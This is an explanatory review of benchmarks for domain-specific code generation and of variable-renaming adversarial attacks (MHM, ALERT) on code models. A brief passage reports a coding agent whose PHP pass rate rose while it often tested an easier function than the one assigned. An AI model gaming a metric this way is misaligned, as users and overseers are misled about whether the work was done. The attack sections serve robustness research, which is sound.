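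and a 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to either side. For GPT-4o-mini on cryptography, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.43 \times 0.57 / 100}$, or 5.0 points, so the interval runs from about 33% to 53%. On system code it runs from about 41% to 61%. On computation, with 1,705 tasks, it runs only from 89% to 92%.

To compare two domains, we need the standard error of the difference. The domains contain different tasks, so we can combine the two errors as

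$$SE_{\text{diff}} = \sqrt{SE_1^2 + SE_2^2}$$

The difference between system code and cryptography is 8 points, with a standard error of 7.0. The 95% interval runs from −6 to 22 points, so we can't tell from these results which of the two is harder for GPT-4o-mini. The difference between computation and cryptography is 47.4 points, with a standard error of 5.0 and a 95% interval of about 38 to 57 points, which is too large to attribute to chance.

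These intervals are probably too narrow, because the tasks aren't independent. The 100 cryptography tasks come from 19 repositories and the 1,705 computation tasks from only 15. Functions from one repository often share helper code and conventions, so a model that fails on one may also fail on others. Miller gives a correction for such clusters and finds that it can more than triple the standard errors on a reading test with several questions per passage. If we triple the errors here, the gap between computation and cryptography is still at least 18 points.

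Averaging over 12 models doesn't help much with this problem. They all attempted the same 100 cryptography tasks, so if those tasks happen to be unusually hard, every model's score is too low. Most models scored lower on cryptography than on system code, but this is weaker evidence than it seems.

### Two failures up close

Zhu and colleagues print parts of two wrong answers from GPT-4o-mini. One comes from a cryptography task about RSA, an encryption method whose public key contains the product $N$ of two secret primes, $p$ and $q$. The function `attack(N, e, d)` must recover the primes from $N$, the public exponent $e$ and the private exponent $d$.

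A standard solution first uses $e$ and $d$ to find $\varphi = (p-1)(q-1)$. Multiplying this out gives $p + q = N + 1 - \varphi$. The program then knows both the sum and the product of the primes, so they are the two solutions of

$$x^2 - (p+q)x + N = 0$$

The discriminant of this equation is $D = (p+q)^2 - 4N$. With toy values $N = 33$ and $\varphi = 20$, the sum $p+q$ is 14 and $D = 196 - 132 = 64$. Its square root is 8, so the primes are $(14 + 8)/2 = 11$ and $(14 - 8)/2 = 3$.

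GPT-4o-mini's answer gets as far as a discriminant and then takes its square root in the wrong way:

```python
sqrt_discriminant = int(discriminant**0.5)      # GPT-4o-mini
sqrt_discriminant = math.isqrt(discriminant)    # correct
```

The first line works for 64. But `**0.5` makes Python convert the number to floating point, which keeps about 16 significant digits and can't represent anything above roughly $1.8 \times 10^{308}$. Each prime in a common 2,048-bit RSA key has more than 300 digits, and the discriminant can have about 600, so Python stops with the error "int too large to convert to float". With a 40-digit discriminant, the program would run without an error but probably return a root whose last few digits are wrong. `math.isqrt` avoids both problems by working in whole numbers of any size.

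Zhu and colleagues found similar errors in answers from DeepSeek and Qwen models, and they conclude that models need more background knowledge in such domains. The training data could well be responsible for these errors. `**0.5` is correct for numbers of ordinary size and is probably much more common on GitHub than `math.isqrt`, which Python has had only since 2019. A model trained mostly on `**0.5` may use it where it gives wrong answers. But people make this mistake too. Dickinson (2019), who proposed adding `math.isqrt` to Python, wrote that an integer square root is "quite easy to get wrong". Even a model that can produce both forms still has to identify that RSA numbers are too large for `**0.5`, which depends partly on how difficult the problem is.

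The other wrong answer is better explained by a lack of exposure. The task is to run `free -b`, a Linux command that prints memory use in bytes, and extract the figures from the line that starts with "Mem". GPT-4o-mini read the amount of shared memory from the wrong column. It also didn't specify the language setting, so its search for "Mem" could fail on a computer that uses another language. None of the 12 models solved this task. Unless the description gives the order of the columns, a model can only know it from having seen the command's output before, though a coding agent could run `free` to find out.

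### Calling a cryptography library and writing one

DomainEval takes its domains from BigCodeBench, an earlier benchmark that tests whether models can use popular Python libraries. According to Zhu and colleagues, BigCodeBench's developers concluded that models are good at cryptography. This seems to contradict the table, where the lowest score is for cryptography.

Zhu and colleagues reply that the two benchmarks test different skills. BigCodeBench tasks require a model to call existing library functions, while DomainEval tasks require it to write such functions. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) gives cryptography's share of BigCodeBench as 5% and lists the libraries involved, including `hashlib`, `cryptography` and `base64`. With `cryptography`, a program can create an encryption key just by calling `Fernet.generate_key()`, because the library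 already handles the large numbers and the other traps. `base64` only rewrites data in a limited set of characters, which isn't encryption.

The reply is plausible, but DomainEval doesn't separate the two skills cleanly. Zhu and colleagues' own example of a cryptography task is this function:

```python
def derive_key(master: bytes) -> bytes:
    derived = HKDF(master, 32, b'', SHA256)
    return derived
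```

`HKDF` is a ready-made function for deriving keys, so the task takes one library call. If the reply is right, models should do much better on tasks like this than on tasks like the RSA attack. Zhu and colleagues don't report separate scores for the two kinds, but they could calculate them from the answers they already have. Comparing those scores would test the reply better than comparing two benchmarks that also differ in their prompts and tests.

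If the distinction holds up, "cryptography" is too broad a category for the question about training data. Far more programs call `hashlib` than implement a hash function or attack RSA, so training data contains many examples of the first kind of task and few of the second. That would support the idea that rarity causes failures, but difficulty would produce the same pattern, since programmers use cryptography libraries because the code inside them is hard to write.

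### Whether training data explains the gaps

Zhu and colleagues didn't measure any training corpus, so their results can't show that models do worse in domains with less training data. The number of tasks per domain is a poor substitute. Computation has 17 times as many tasks as cryptography because its repositories have more functions with tests, and the list of banned strings probably removed more system code than numerical code. The task counts also don't follow the scores closely. Visualization has more tasks than basic operation, but its score is almost 13 points lower.

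They also didn't make the domains equally difficult. They compare code length and find that computation tasks are the longest, averaging 63 lines against 34 to 42 in the other domains. This rules out the simplest version of the objection, that computation scores are high because the functions are short. But the count includes the surrounding code given to the model, and a long context can make a task easier. Comparing experienced programmers' success rates on a sample of tasks from each domain would be a better check of difficulty. The order of domains is similar across models, but this could be because the models learned from similar corpora or because some domains have harder tasks.

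Memorisation could also raise the computation scores. The reference solutions are public, and copies of code from NumPy and pandas probably appear in many other repositories, so a model may partly recall the answer. Zhu and colleagues say their pipeline can produce new tasks from recent code, which would reduce this problem, but they don't compare scores on old and new code. If memorisation explains part of the gap, training data is still the cause, but through repeated copies of particular answers rather than too little practice in cryptography.

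The scores allow a rough check of whether rare domains suffer because they compete with common ones for limited model capacity. If they do, the gap should shrink in larger models with similar training data. In the three tested sizes of Meta's CodeLlama, the gap between computation and cryptography is 45 points with 7 billion parameters, 53 with 13 billion and 45 with 34 billion, so almost five times as many parameters made no visible difference. Each cryptography score has an error of about 5 points, so a modest effect is still possible, but these results don't support the idea that capacity is the main limit.

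The comparison between Llama-2-13b-chat and CodeLlama-13b-Instruct comes closest to testing the effect of training data. Meta made CodeLlama by training Llama 2 further, mostly on code, so the two models share a starting point and a size. Zhu and colleagues stress that gaps between domains remain after this training, but they also shrank. The computation score hardly changed (80.9% to 80.3%), while the score on system code rose from 19% to 34% and the score on cryptography from 12% to 27%. The standard deviation across domains fell from 24.97 to 19.90 points.

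More practice with code therefore seems to help most in the domains where a model is weakest, as the hypothesis about training data predicts. But the comparison isn't a controlled experiment, because Meta increased the total amount of code rather than the share of any one domain, and the two models also differ in how Meta taught them to follow instructions. Llama-2-13b-chat is a general chatbot with extensive safety training, and some cryptography tasks require attacks, so refusals may partly explain its 12%.

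## Tests on application software and industrial code

DomainEval sorts tasks by kind of programming and uses only Python. Other benchmarks sort them by kind of product or industry, and some report results for models from late 2025 and 2026. *IndustryCode* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on problems from fields such as finance, mining and chip design. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, solved 68.1% of the subproblems but only 42.5% of the complete problems.

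Zeng and colleagues took code that companies run in production, most of it unpublished, then rewrote it by hand and made it harder. A model is therefore unlikely to have memorised the answers, which is a risk with DomainEval's public functions. The benchmark has 125 problems, split into 579 sub-problems, in Python, C++, MATLAB and the statistics language Stata. One problem is to build a system for analysing a trading strategy, with sub-problems for computing moving averages of prices, turning them into trading signals, and testing the strategy on a series of prices. The model writes one function at a time, with its earlier functions in the prompt. Tests compare most results with known correct values, and a language model judges the few answers that are hard to check numerically.

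The overall scores exaggerate some differences between models. Zeng and colleagues give the four languages equal weight, but judging by the percentages, only two of the 106 test problems use Stata. GPT-5.2 scores 32.4% on complete problems and GPT-5.1 scores 18.9%, yet GPT-5.2 solved only two more problems. If we count problems instead of averaging across languages, Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro tie at 42 of 106, or about 40%.

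### Scores by industry

Models average 62.35% accuracy on sub-problems in finance and business, 59.18% in information technology and 33.50% in semiconductors and microelectronics. On complete problems, accuracy is 42.08% in information technology and 21.88% in semiconductors. Zeng and colleagues think models lack the specialised knowledge that chip design requires.

That may be right, but the collection has only four semiconductor problems, compared with 14 in finance and 11 in information technology. Aerospace, which the abstract mentions, has two. Replacing one semiconductor problem that no model solves with one that every model solves would raise the field's average on complete problems by at least 25 points.

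Splitting the problems into parts doesn't help much, because a model that fails on one part of a problem is more likely to fail on the others. The Python problems in the test set have about three parts each, and Opus 4.5 solves 61.8% of those parts. If its successes were independent and completing a problem required solving every part, it would complete about 24% of the problems. It completes 36.5%, so its failures seem to be concentrated in certain problems.

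All four semiconductor problems are in C++, but the language doesn't seem to explain the low score. Across the 21 configurations, average accuracy on sub-problems is 50% in both Python and C++, and 51% in MATLAB. Since MATLAB is much rarer than Python in public code, this is mild evidence against the idea that accuracy in a language simply depends on how common it is in the training data. The problems differ between languages, though, so the MATLAB ones may just be easier. Average accuracy on complete problems is lower in MATLAB (19%) than in Python (28%), but a model must get almost nine parts right, on average, to solve a MATLAB problem.

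Zeng and colleagues also sorted the failures by type. Syntax errors account for 32.8%, misunderstood questions for 30.2%, invented functions and similar hallucinations for 19.6%, and faulty reasoning for only 8.4%. They conclude that models reason well but were trained on too little code from these industries. However, they didn't measure any training data, and a model can also misunderstand a question because the question is complicated or badly written. Each model also had only one attempt, whereas a coding agent would get an error message for most syntax errors and invented functions and could fix them.

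### Unit tests for real projects

*XREPOTEST* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) evaluates 14 models, including some newer ones such as DeepSeek V4-pro, on a different task. The models write unit tests, which are short programs that check whether one function works. The benchmark has 3,642 functions from real projects in Rust, Go, Julia, PHP and Ruby. An answer passes only if every test in it runs and succeeds. When the prompt contained only the function and the outline of its class, no model passed more than 27% of the time in any language.

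Le and colleagues divide the projects into six domains and compare pass rates in a chart that gives no exact figures. Models do best on data structures and algorithms, and their results in more specialised domains are lower and vary more. Le and colleagues suggest that models are more familiar with algorithms because many public exercises and benchmarks use them. This explanation is a version of the frequency account.

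The comparison is too narrow to support that explanation over others. The algorithms group appears to contain only 164 functions, from one project in each of three languages, so we can't separate the effect of the domain from the effect of the project. Two of the three projects are collections of textbook algorithms. A function that sorts a list needs no database, server or configuration file, so it is easier to test than a function from a web framework, even for a programmer who knows both equally well.

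### Twelve application domains

The broadest comparison of application domains, *Top General Performance = Top Domain Performance?* by Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024), tests older models. Their benchmark, DomainCodeBench, has 2,400 tasks in 15 languages, with 200 tasks in each of 12 domains. They chose the domains by analysing which topics came up most often on sites such as Stack Overflow and Hacker News between 2020 and mid-2024. They then picked functions from popular GitHub projects, leaving out general algorithms, and wrote new descriptions by hand so that a model couldn't benefit from having seen the original comments.

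Each prompt gives the model the description and the function's first line, and CodeBLEU measures how similar the generated code is to the original. Zheng and colleagues tested ten models, generating each answer three times. The table shows the average for all ten models and the results for the two most relevant to the comparison with HumanEval.

| Application domain | Mean of ten models | DeepSeekCoder-33B | GPT-4 |
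|---|---|---|---|
| Blockchain | 45.19 | 52.75 | 46.83 |
| Robotics | 41.30 | 48.54 | 42.26 |
| Desktop applications | 40.98 | 46.29 | 43.15 |
| Cloud services | 40.65 | 44.32 | 39.10 |
| Mobile applications | 39.75 | 44.33 | 46.33 |
| Internet of things | 39.29 | 43.45 | 39.46 |
| Distributed systems | 38.20 | 42.27 | 40.58 |
| Games | 36.39 | 39.71 | 41.13 |
| Deep learning | 36.33 | 39.89 | 36.47 |
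| Data analysis | 35.91 | 39.65 | 39.02 |
| Enterprise applications | 35.58 | 39.64 | 36.40 |
| Web | 33.89 | 38.88 | 34.45 |

Blockchain is the best domain for nine of the ten models, and web development is the worst for seven.

The models also rank differently than they do on HumanEval. GPT-4 passes 83.5% of HumanEval's problems and DeepSeekCoder-33B passes 50.6%, but DeepSeekCoder-33B scores highest in 10 of the 12 domains, all except games and mobile applications, where GPT-4 leads. Zheng and colleagues conclude that a model's general coding ability doesn't reliably predict its ability in a particular domain.

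The scoring method could also explain the reversal, because HumanEval runs the programs and DomainCodeBench doesn't. The nine open models learned to continue code from public repositories, so they may match its style better than GPT-4, a chat model. They may also have memorised some of the original functions, since the tasks come from pre-2023 GitHub data and the new descriptions don't change the code.

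Benchmarks that run the code provide a way to check this. *FullStack Bench* (2024), from ByteDance's Seed Foundation Code Team, has 3,374 problems in 16 languages and 11 named domains. Half are translations of the other half between Chinese and English, so there are 1,687 different problems, and an answer must pass an average of 4.5 tests. These are the scores of four of the 27 tested models:

| Model | Overall | Desktop and web | Data analysis |
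|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-34B-Instruct | 29.22 | 43.71 | 37.56 |
| DeepSeekCoder-33B-Instruct | 48.61 | 49.49 | 65.99 |
| GPT-4o | 61.77 | 48.47 | 74.37 |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 65.62 | 51.53 | 72.59 |

GPT-4o is 13 points ahead of DeepSeekCoder-33B overall, but one point behind on desktop and web development. So a large general advantage can disappear in one domain, even when models are scored by running their code. This supports Zheng and colleagues' conclusion, though the OpenAI model here is newer and this version of DeepSeekCoder was trained to follow instructions.

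### Why web code scores low in DomainCodeBench

The low web scores don't fit the idea that models do badly on rare kinds of software. Web libraries and frameworks were the largest class, at 31%, in the sample of popular GitHub repositories that Zanartu and colleagues counted. Blockchain software is far less common. If frequency determined the scores, web development would be near the top of the table and blockchain near the bottom.

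CodeBLEU may account for part of this surprising order. One of GPT-4's wrong answers shows how its tolerance of small but serious errors could help blockchain. The task is to send a transaction to a smart contract, which is a program stored on a blockchain. GPT-4's function, as Zheng and colleagues print it, differs from the original only in the last line:

```go
return c.transact(opts, &c.address, input)   // original
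return c.transact(opts, &opts.From, input)   // GPT-4
```

The original passes on the contract's address, while GPT-4's version passes on the sender's address, so the transaction goes to the wrong place. The rest of the function, which prepares the data and handles errors in the standard way for Go, is identical in both versions. GPT-4's version would therefore get a high CodeBLEU score even though it doesn't work.

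Web code may suffer from the opposite problem. These two pieces of JavaScript produce the same list, but they share few runs of tokens and have different syntax trees:

```javascript
const names = users.map(u => u.name);

const names = [];
for (const u of users) names.push(u.name);
```

CodeBLEU scores will be low in a domain where programmers have many equally good options, even if all the programs work. Zheng and colleagues chose CodeBLEU because running 2,400 tasks across so many frameworks and languages would have been too complicated and expensive.

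*On the Effectiveness of Large Language Models in Domain-Specific Code Generation* (Gu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) provides more direct evidence that repetitive code raises these scores. Gu and colleagues tested three models on functions that use one of six libraries, three for web development in Go and three for games in C++. CodeLlama-7B had a CodeBLEU of 19.63 on general Go code but 60.39 on functions that use gRPC-go, a library that lets programs on different computers call each other. Gu and colleagues read these functions and found that many follow the same pattern. On the other two Go libraries, CodeLlama scored 18.07 and 13.13. A benchmark's score for web development in Go therefore depends heavily on which library it uses.

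The results from FullStack Bench also suggest that the low web scores in DomainCodeBench depend on how the models are tested. On FullStack Bench, CodeLlama-34B does much better on desktop and web problems than it does overall, and DeepSeekCoder-33B does slightly better. On DomainCodeBench, web development is among the weakest domains for both model families. The benchmarks differ in their tasks as well as their scoring, so CodeBLEU may not be the only reason for the difference.

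The strongest models tested on FullStack Bench are weak in desktop and web development. Scores in that category range only from 35.54% for a model with 1.3 billion parameters to 51.53% for o1-preview, while scores in mathematics range from 18.18% to 81.47%. Perhaps web tasks depend less on reasoning, where the newer models improved most. Unclear questions or overly strict tests could also limit the scores.

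The frequency of web code in training data could explain why the weaker models do relatively well on web problems, since a model with limited capacity gains most from learning common material. They would also do relatively well if the web questions were easier. Domains are hard to compare because the team removed every question that all six models in a chosen set answered correctly, which may have removed more easy questions from some domains than from others.

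### Frequency at the level of libraries

Web development may be too broad a domain to test the frequency account, because a model's training data can contain a lot of web code but very little that uses a particular web library. Gu and colleagues write that scores tend to drop more for less popular libraries, such as Prometheus, probably because less public code uses them. As a rough check, the table uses their data to compare the number of functions they collected for each library with ChatGPT's CodeBLEU score.

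| Library | Language and domain | Functions collected | ChatGPT's CodeBLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreal Engine | C++, games | 184,808 | 10.57 |
| gRPC-go | Go, web | 129,803 | 12.15 |
| Cocos2d-x | C++, games | 27,119 | 12.92 |
| Gin | Go, web | 21,161 | 17.73 |
| Bgfx | C++, games | 12,285 | 8.09 |
| Prometheus | Go, web | 11,708 | 12.17 |

ChatGPT's scores don't consistently rise with the function counts. Gu and colleagues found 11 times as many functions for gRPC-go as for Prometheus, but ChatGPT scores the same on both. Unreal Engine has the most functions and the second-lowest score. This is weak evidence against the frequency account, because the counts come from GitHub projects with more than 50 stars rather than from ChatGPT's training corpus, and CodeBLEU has the problems already described.

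Gu and colleagues' best-known figure, a 51.48% fall in ChatGPT's CodeBLEU score on domain-specific code, also mixes programming languages. It compares the average for all six libraries with general code in Go. For the three Go libraries alone, the fall is about 45%.

### Missing context and missing training data

A model can lack information because the prompt leaves out something that exists only inside the project, such as the name of a company's own database function (missing context). It can also lack public information that is useful in many projects, such as how to call a well-known library, because that information was too rare in the corpus for the model to learn (missing training data).

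A model can't learn what one company named its database function from more training on other projects, but it can find the name by opening the right file. Failures caused by too little training and by missing project context may look the same in the output, because in both cases the model calls a function that doesn't exist.

Five experienced programmers sorted the failures in DomainCodeBench by cause. They developed the categories on a 10% sample and then applied them to every model's outputs. The frequencies sum to more than 1 because one output can have several causes.

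| Cause | Frequency |
|---|---|
| Not enough understanding of the project's background | 0.97 |
| Limited understanding of the domain's libraries | 0.77 |
| Unfamiliarity with the domain's algorithms or workflows | 0.66 |
| Not enough understanding of the requirements | 0.50 |
| Weakness in a rare programming language | 0.02 |

The most common cause is mainly a lack of context. In one example, an accounting program has to check that each company has only one account for the current year's earnings. The original code calls `_read_group`, a database function that the project provides. GPT-4 instead loops over `self.accounts`, which doesn't exist. The prompt contained only a description and the first line of the function, so GPT-4 couldn't look up what the project provides. A frequency of 0.97 is unsurprising when models can't see the projects they are writing code for.

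The next two causes could reflect missing training data. In one library failure, the task is to watch a file for changes in Neovim, a text editor. The correct code calls `vim.loop.new_fs_event()`, but GPT-4 calls `create_watcher`, which isn't defined. Neovim's functions are public, so a model could have learned them. The blockchain error belongs to the third group, because GPT-4 confused the contract's address with the sender's.

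The low figure for rare languages suggests that few of the failures occur because a language is scarce in the training data, even though the benchmark includes less common languages such as Solidity and Lua. But the programmers could see only the outputs, not the training data. They used the rare-language category mostly for incomplete or repetitive code, so they could have classified an error caused by too little Lua training data under libraries instead.

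### What happens when models get more context

Zheng and colleagues report that adding domain-specific knowledge to the prompt improves performance by around 38.17%. This figure matches the nine open models' average relative gain in CodeBLEU when the prompt included similar code from the same project and the project's own functions that the original solution uses. The average absolute gain was 14.8 CodeBLEU points. Zheng and colleagues took the list of functions from the original solution, which a developer wouldn't have, so the result is closer to an upper limit than to a normal gain.

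Most of that improvement comes from information about the project. When the prompt only named the outside library functions the solution needs, the score rose by an average of 3.5 points. Adding similar code from the same project raised it by 7 to 13 points, depending on the model. Zheng and colleagues interpret this to mean that models struggle to use a library function even when given its name, and that a worked example helps more. That is plausible and would point to a gap in training rather than in context. But similar code also contains the project's variable names and coding conventions, and a model that copies them gets a higher CodeBLEU score even if its program still fails.

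Even if adding information to the prompt produced more working programs, the gain wouldn't show whether the model had lacked training data or project context. Library documentation can make up for a gap in training, and project files can make up for missing context. Failures that remain when the model has all the information it needs are more informative because missing context can't explain them, though they could still come from the difficulty of the task rather than a lack of training data.

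Gu and colleagues' hand check of 200 functions written by ChatGPT shows how easy it is to confuse the two causes. They judged 16% of the functions correct, and found that 39.5% left out a needed library call and 26% used a wrong one. They conclude that models don't know the libraries well enough, but ChatGPT had received only the first line of each function, with no description. One first line contained little more than the function's name, `RegisterRouter`. The original function creates a group of web addresses for one version of the program's interface and passes the group to another part of the project. ChatGPT wrote a function that adds a test page. Gu and colleagues count this as misuse of the Gin library, but the call to Gin is valid. Even an expert in Gin couldn't have guessed from the first line that this project groups its addresses by version number.

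XRepoTest gives better evidence on context because it runs the code. When the prompt included the whole file around a function, Claude Sonnet 4.5's pass rate rose from 12.8% to 21.2% in Rust and from 23.7% to 34.1% in Go, but GPT-5.2's pass rate in Ruby fell from 25.8% to 13.0%. Across the models that Le and colleagues analysed, the share of Rust answers that failed because of invented or misused functions dropped from 48% to 36%, but in Julia it stayed at around 50%. The surrounding file therefore supplies some of the missing information, but how much it helps depends on the language and the model.

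Letting a model explore the project helps much more. Le and colleagues gave Claude Code, a coding agent, full access to each project on a smaller set of functions, so it could read files, run its tests and correct them. Its pass rate was 98.4% in Go and 78.6% in Ruby, compared with 42.6% and 30.0% for the same model answering once without access. The model's training was the same in both conditions, so lack of training data can't have made these tasks impossible for it. The agent also had several attempts and saw error messages, so context alone may not explain the whole gain.

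However, pass rates can hide a different failure. In PHP, the agent's pass rate rose from 48.3% to 59.8%, but the share of its answers that called the function they were meant to test fell from 98.9% to 27.6%. The agent often tested an easier function instead.

### Which gaps recur and which depend on the metric

Across these benchmarks, models do better on self-contained code than on code that depends on a particular project or specialised library. In DomainEval, they solve far more numerical tasks than system or cryptography tasks. In XRepoTest, they do best on textbook algorithms. Gu and colleagues found lower scores on most library-specific code than on general code. The DomainEval and XRepoTest results come from running programs, so CodeBLEU can't explain them. But self-contained code is also more common in exercises, easier to write without extra context and easier to test, and none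 of these benchmarks separates the effects of these three differences.

Scores on data analysis vary even more between benchmarks than scores on web development. Data analysis is DeepSeekCoder-33B's best domain in FullStack Bench, at 65.99%, but one of its three worst in DomainCodeBench. DomainEval's results are closer to FullStack Bench's, with the highest scores on computation tasks, many of which come from NumPy and pandas. The results depend on both the kind of task and the scoring. FullStack Bench's questions are similar to those in a job interview, while DomainCodeBench uses functions from inside larger projects.

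For blockchain and games, these benchmarks provide only CodeBLEU scores. Blockchain ranks first in DomainCodeBench, but it might not if someone ran the programs. Games score below average in DomainCodeBench, and in Gu and colleagues' study ChatGPT did worse on game libraries than on web libraries. Both results may partly reflect how much the wording of game code varies.

The semiconductor gap comes from only four problems, and the other benchmarks don't test that field. Models score below average on deep learning in DomainCodeBench, and several models, including o1-preview, are weak at machine learning in FullStack Bench. This gap may recur across benchmarks, but the percentages imply that FullStack Bench has only 80 machine-learning problems, half of them translations.

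Differences within a domain can be almost as large as differences between domains. In DomainCodeBench, nine models average 31.24 on tasks for the game library libGDX and 39.76 on tasks for Cocos2d-x, another game library. That gap is 8.5 points, while the range across all 12 domains is 11 points. Code models also scored higher on Cocos2d-x than on the other game libraries in Gu and colleagues' study, where many of its functions were repetitive code connecting C++ to Lua. Similar repetition may have raised its score in DomainCodeBench.

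Unreal Engine is the most promising case for testing the effect of training data. StarCoder2-3B scores 40.38 on Unreal tasks, while CodeLlama-34B, which has more than ten times as many parameters and does better in all 12 domains, scores 26.80. All four StarCoder models score above 40 on these tasks, and none of the CodeLlama or DeepSeekCoder models reaches 36. The StarCoder models may have trained on more Unreal code, or on copies of these functions. Their training data comes from The Stack, which is public, so researchers could search it for both.

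## Attacks that search for a natural variable name that changes the answer

A model may score low in one domain because the tasks there are harder. Renaming a variable avoids this problem because it changes neither what the program does nor the correct answer. If the model's answer changes, it must have depended on the name.

Early attacks of this kind paid little attention to which names they used. MHM, an attack from 2020, draws replacement names at random from a large fixed collection and uses the model's output to decide which changes to keep. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code*, objected that many of the resulting programs would look wrong to a developer. Their example is a C function that checks whether a buffer, a temporary store of data, is empty:

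```c
static int buffer_empty(Buffer *buffer)
{
    return buffer->offset == 0;
}
```

MHM changed a model's answer by renaming the variable `buffer` to `qmp_async_cmd_handler`. ALERT, Yang and colleagues' attack, changed it by renaming `buffer` to `queue`. All three versions of the code run the same way, but a human reviewer would probably reject MHM's. Yang and colleagues therefore argue that an adversarial example should preserve both what the code does and what it means to readers. Meeting this requirement makes ALERT more informative about everyday use, because a programmer might well call a buffer `queue`.

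### How ALERT finds a name

ALERT first generates candidate names for each variable. It uses CodeBERT to suggest names that fit the surrounding code, because CodeBERT was trained to fill in hidden tokens. ALERT splits a name such as `index2dict` into the fragments `index`, `2` and `dict`, and CodeBERT predicts replacements for each fragment.

A name can fit the code and still mean something quite different. ALERT therefore compares embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that a model computes to represent each fragment in its context. If $u$ is the embedding of the old name and $v$ that of the new one, their cosine similarity is

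$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. In the experiments, ALERT generates 60 candidates for each place where a variable occurs and keeps the 30 most similar. It also removes keywords and invalid names.

Next, ALERT works out which variables influence the answer most. It hides one occurrence of a variable at a time and measures how far the model's confidence in the correct answer falls. The importance of a variable $x$ is the sum of these falls:

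$$I(x) = \sum_{i} \left[ M(c) - M(c_{-i}) \right]$$

Here $M(c)$ is the model's confidence in the correct answer for program $c$, and $c_{-i}$ is the same program with occurrence $i$ of the variable hidden. Suppose the confidence is 0.80 for the original function, 0.65 with the first occurrence of `buffer` hidden, and 0.70 with the second hidden. The importance of `buffer` is then 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.25.

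A greedy search starts with the most important variable and tries every candidate name for it. If one of them changes the answer, the attack succeeds. Otherwise the search keeps the name that lowered the model's confidence most and moves on to the next variable.

This greedy search is fast, but it can miss better combinations of names because it chooses a name for the first variable before it tries the second. If it fails, ALERT runs a genetic search. The genetic search starts with several versions of the program, each with one variable renamed, then combines their renamings and makes random changes. After each round, it keeps the versions that lower the model's confidence most.

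ALERT doesn't need access to a model's parameters, but it does need the model's confidence in each answer, which a commercial chatbot may not provide.

### Success rates and human ratings

Yang and colleagues attacked CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, a related model that also learns how values pass between variables. They fine-tuned both models for three tasks. In vulnerability prediction, the model predicts whether a C function from the open-source projects FFmpeg and QEMU contains a security fault. In clone detection, it predicts whether two Java methods do the same job. In authorship attribution, it identifies which of about 70 competition entrants wrote a Python program.

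The table gives each model's accuracy before the attack and the attack success rates. Yang and colleagues gave MHM the same natural names as ALERT, so the last two columns differ only in the search method.

| Task | Model | Accuracy | MHM with ALERT's names | ALERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability prediction | CodeBERT | 63.76% | 35.66% | 53.62% |
| Vulnerability prediction | GraphCodeBERT | 63.65% | 55.17% | 76.95% |
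| Clone detection | CodeBERT | 96.97% | 20.05% | 27.79% |
| Clone detection | GraphCodeBERT | 97.36% | 3.42% | 7.96% |
| Authorship attribution | CodeBERT | 90.35% | 19.27% | 35.78% |
| Authorship attribution | GraphCodeBERT | 89.48% | 32.11% | 61.47% |

The greedy search produces most of ALERT's successful attacks. Adding the genetic search raised the success rate by 1 to 6 points in five of the six cases, and by 15 points for GraphCodeBERT on authorship.

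To check whether the names were natural, Yang and colleagues asked four programmers to rate changes to 100 short C functions. The raters saw the original and altered functions with the changed names highlighted, and scored the statement "The new variable name looks natural and preserves the original meaning" from 1 to 5. ALERT's changes averaged 3.95. The paper gives the original MHM's average as 2.18 in its introduction and 1.86 in its results section.

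All four raters preferred ALERT's names, but four is a small sample. A larger problem is that a good rating shows that a name is acceptable, not that programmers often choose it. With 30 candidates per variable, ALERT can try 150 names on a function with five variables, so ordinary renaming may rarely cause an error even when ALERT's success rate is above 50%.

### Why success varies so much

The attacks on vulnerability prediction probably succeed so often in large part because the models perform that task badly. The models are right 64% of the time, while random guessing would be right about half the time. If a model classified some functions reliably and guessed the rest, 64% accuracy would mean that it classified 28% reliably and got another 36% right by chance. More than half of its correct answers would then be lucky, and a small change could easily reverse them.

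Results on an easier dataset fit this explanation. In *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code*, Du, Wen and colleagues (2023) ran ALERT against CodeBERT on OWASP, a collection of Java programs for testing security tools. CodeBERT's accuracy there was 98.70%, and ALERT succeeded on only 4.23% of the programs. The same attack on the same pre-trained model can succeed more than 50% of the time or less than 5%, depending on the dataset used for fine-tuning and testing.

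ALERT succeeds much more often against GraphCodeBERT than against CodeBERT on vulnerability prediction and authorship attribution, even though the two models are equally accurate on these tasks, so accuracy can't explain the difference. GraphCodeBERT was trained on how values pass between variables, but it evidently still depends on their names.

GraphCodeBERT seems much more robust than CodeBERT on clone detection, but that result may depend on the details of fine-tuning. *Variable Renaming-Based Adversarial Test Generation for Code Model* (Wen, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark led from the University of Luxembourg, repeated the greedy search with the same kind of names. The success rate for CodeBERT was 23.67%, close to the 23.20% that Yang and colleagues found, but the rate for GraphCodeBERT was 17.50%, compared with 6.75% in their study. Wen and colleagues had set up GraphCodeBERT's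 output slightly differently for this task, which may partly explain the higher rate.

Authorship attribution is a special case because variable names are legitimate evidence of who wrote the code. Programmers have naming habits, so even a perfect model might change its answer when the names change. A successful attack on this task is therefore weaker evidence of a defect than a successful attack on clone detection, where names shouldn't affect the answer.

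Du and colleagues found that attacks generally succeed more often on programs with more identifiers, which give them more names to change.

### Effective attacks and natural names

Du and colleagues compared ALERT with four other attacks on CodeBERT and two models that can generate text, CodeGPT and PLBART. The tasks were clone detection, vulnerability detection and writing a one-sentence summary of a function. The table shows results averaged over all nine combinations of model and task. "Queries" is the average number of times the attack ran the model per program.

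| Attack | Where the new names come from | Success rate | Queries | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MHM | random choice | 57.83% | 1,614 | 4.39 |
| WIR-Random | random choice, most important variables first | 38.77% | 213 | 0.52 |
| ACCENT | names with similar embeddings | 36.40% | 160 | 2.75 |
| ALERT | CodeBERT's suggestions | 20.32% | 1,946 | 4.31 |
| StyleTransfer | no new names, changes to the code's structure | 12.12% | 446 | 14.72 |

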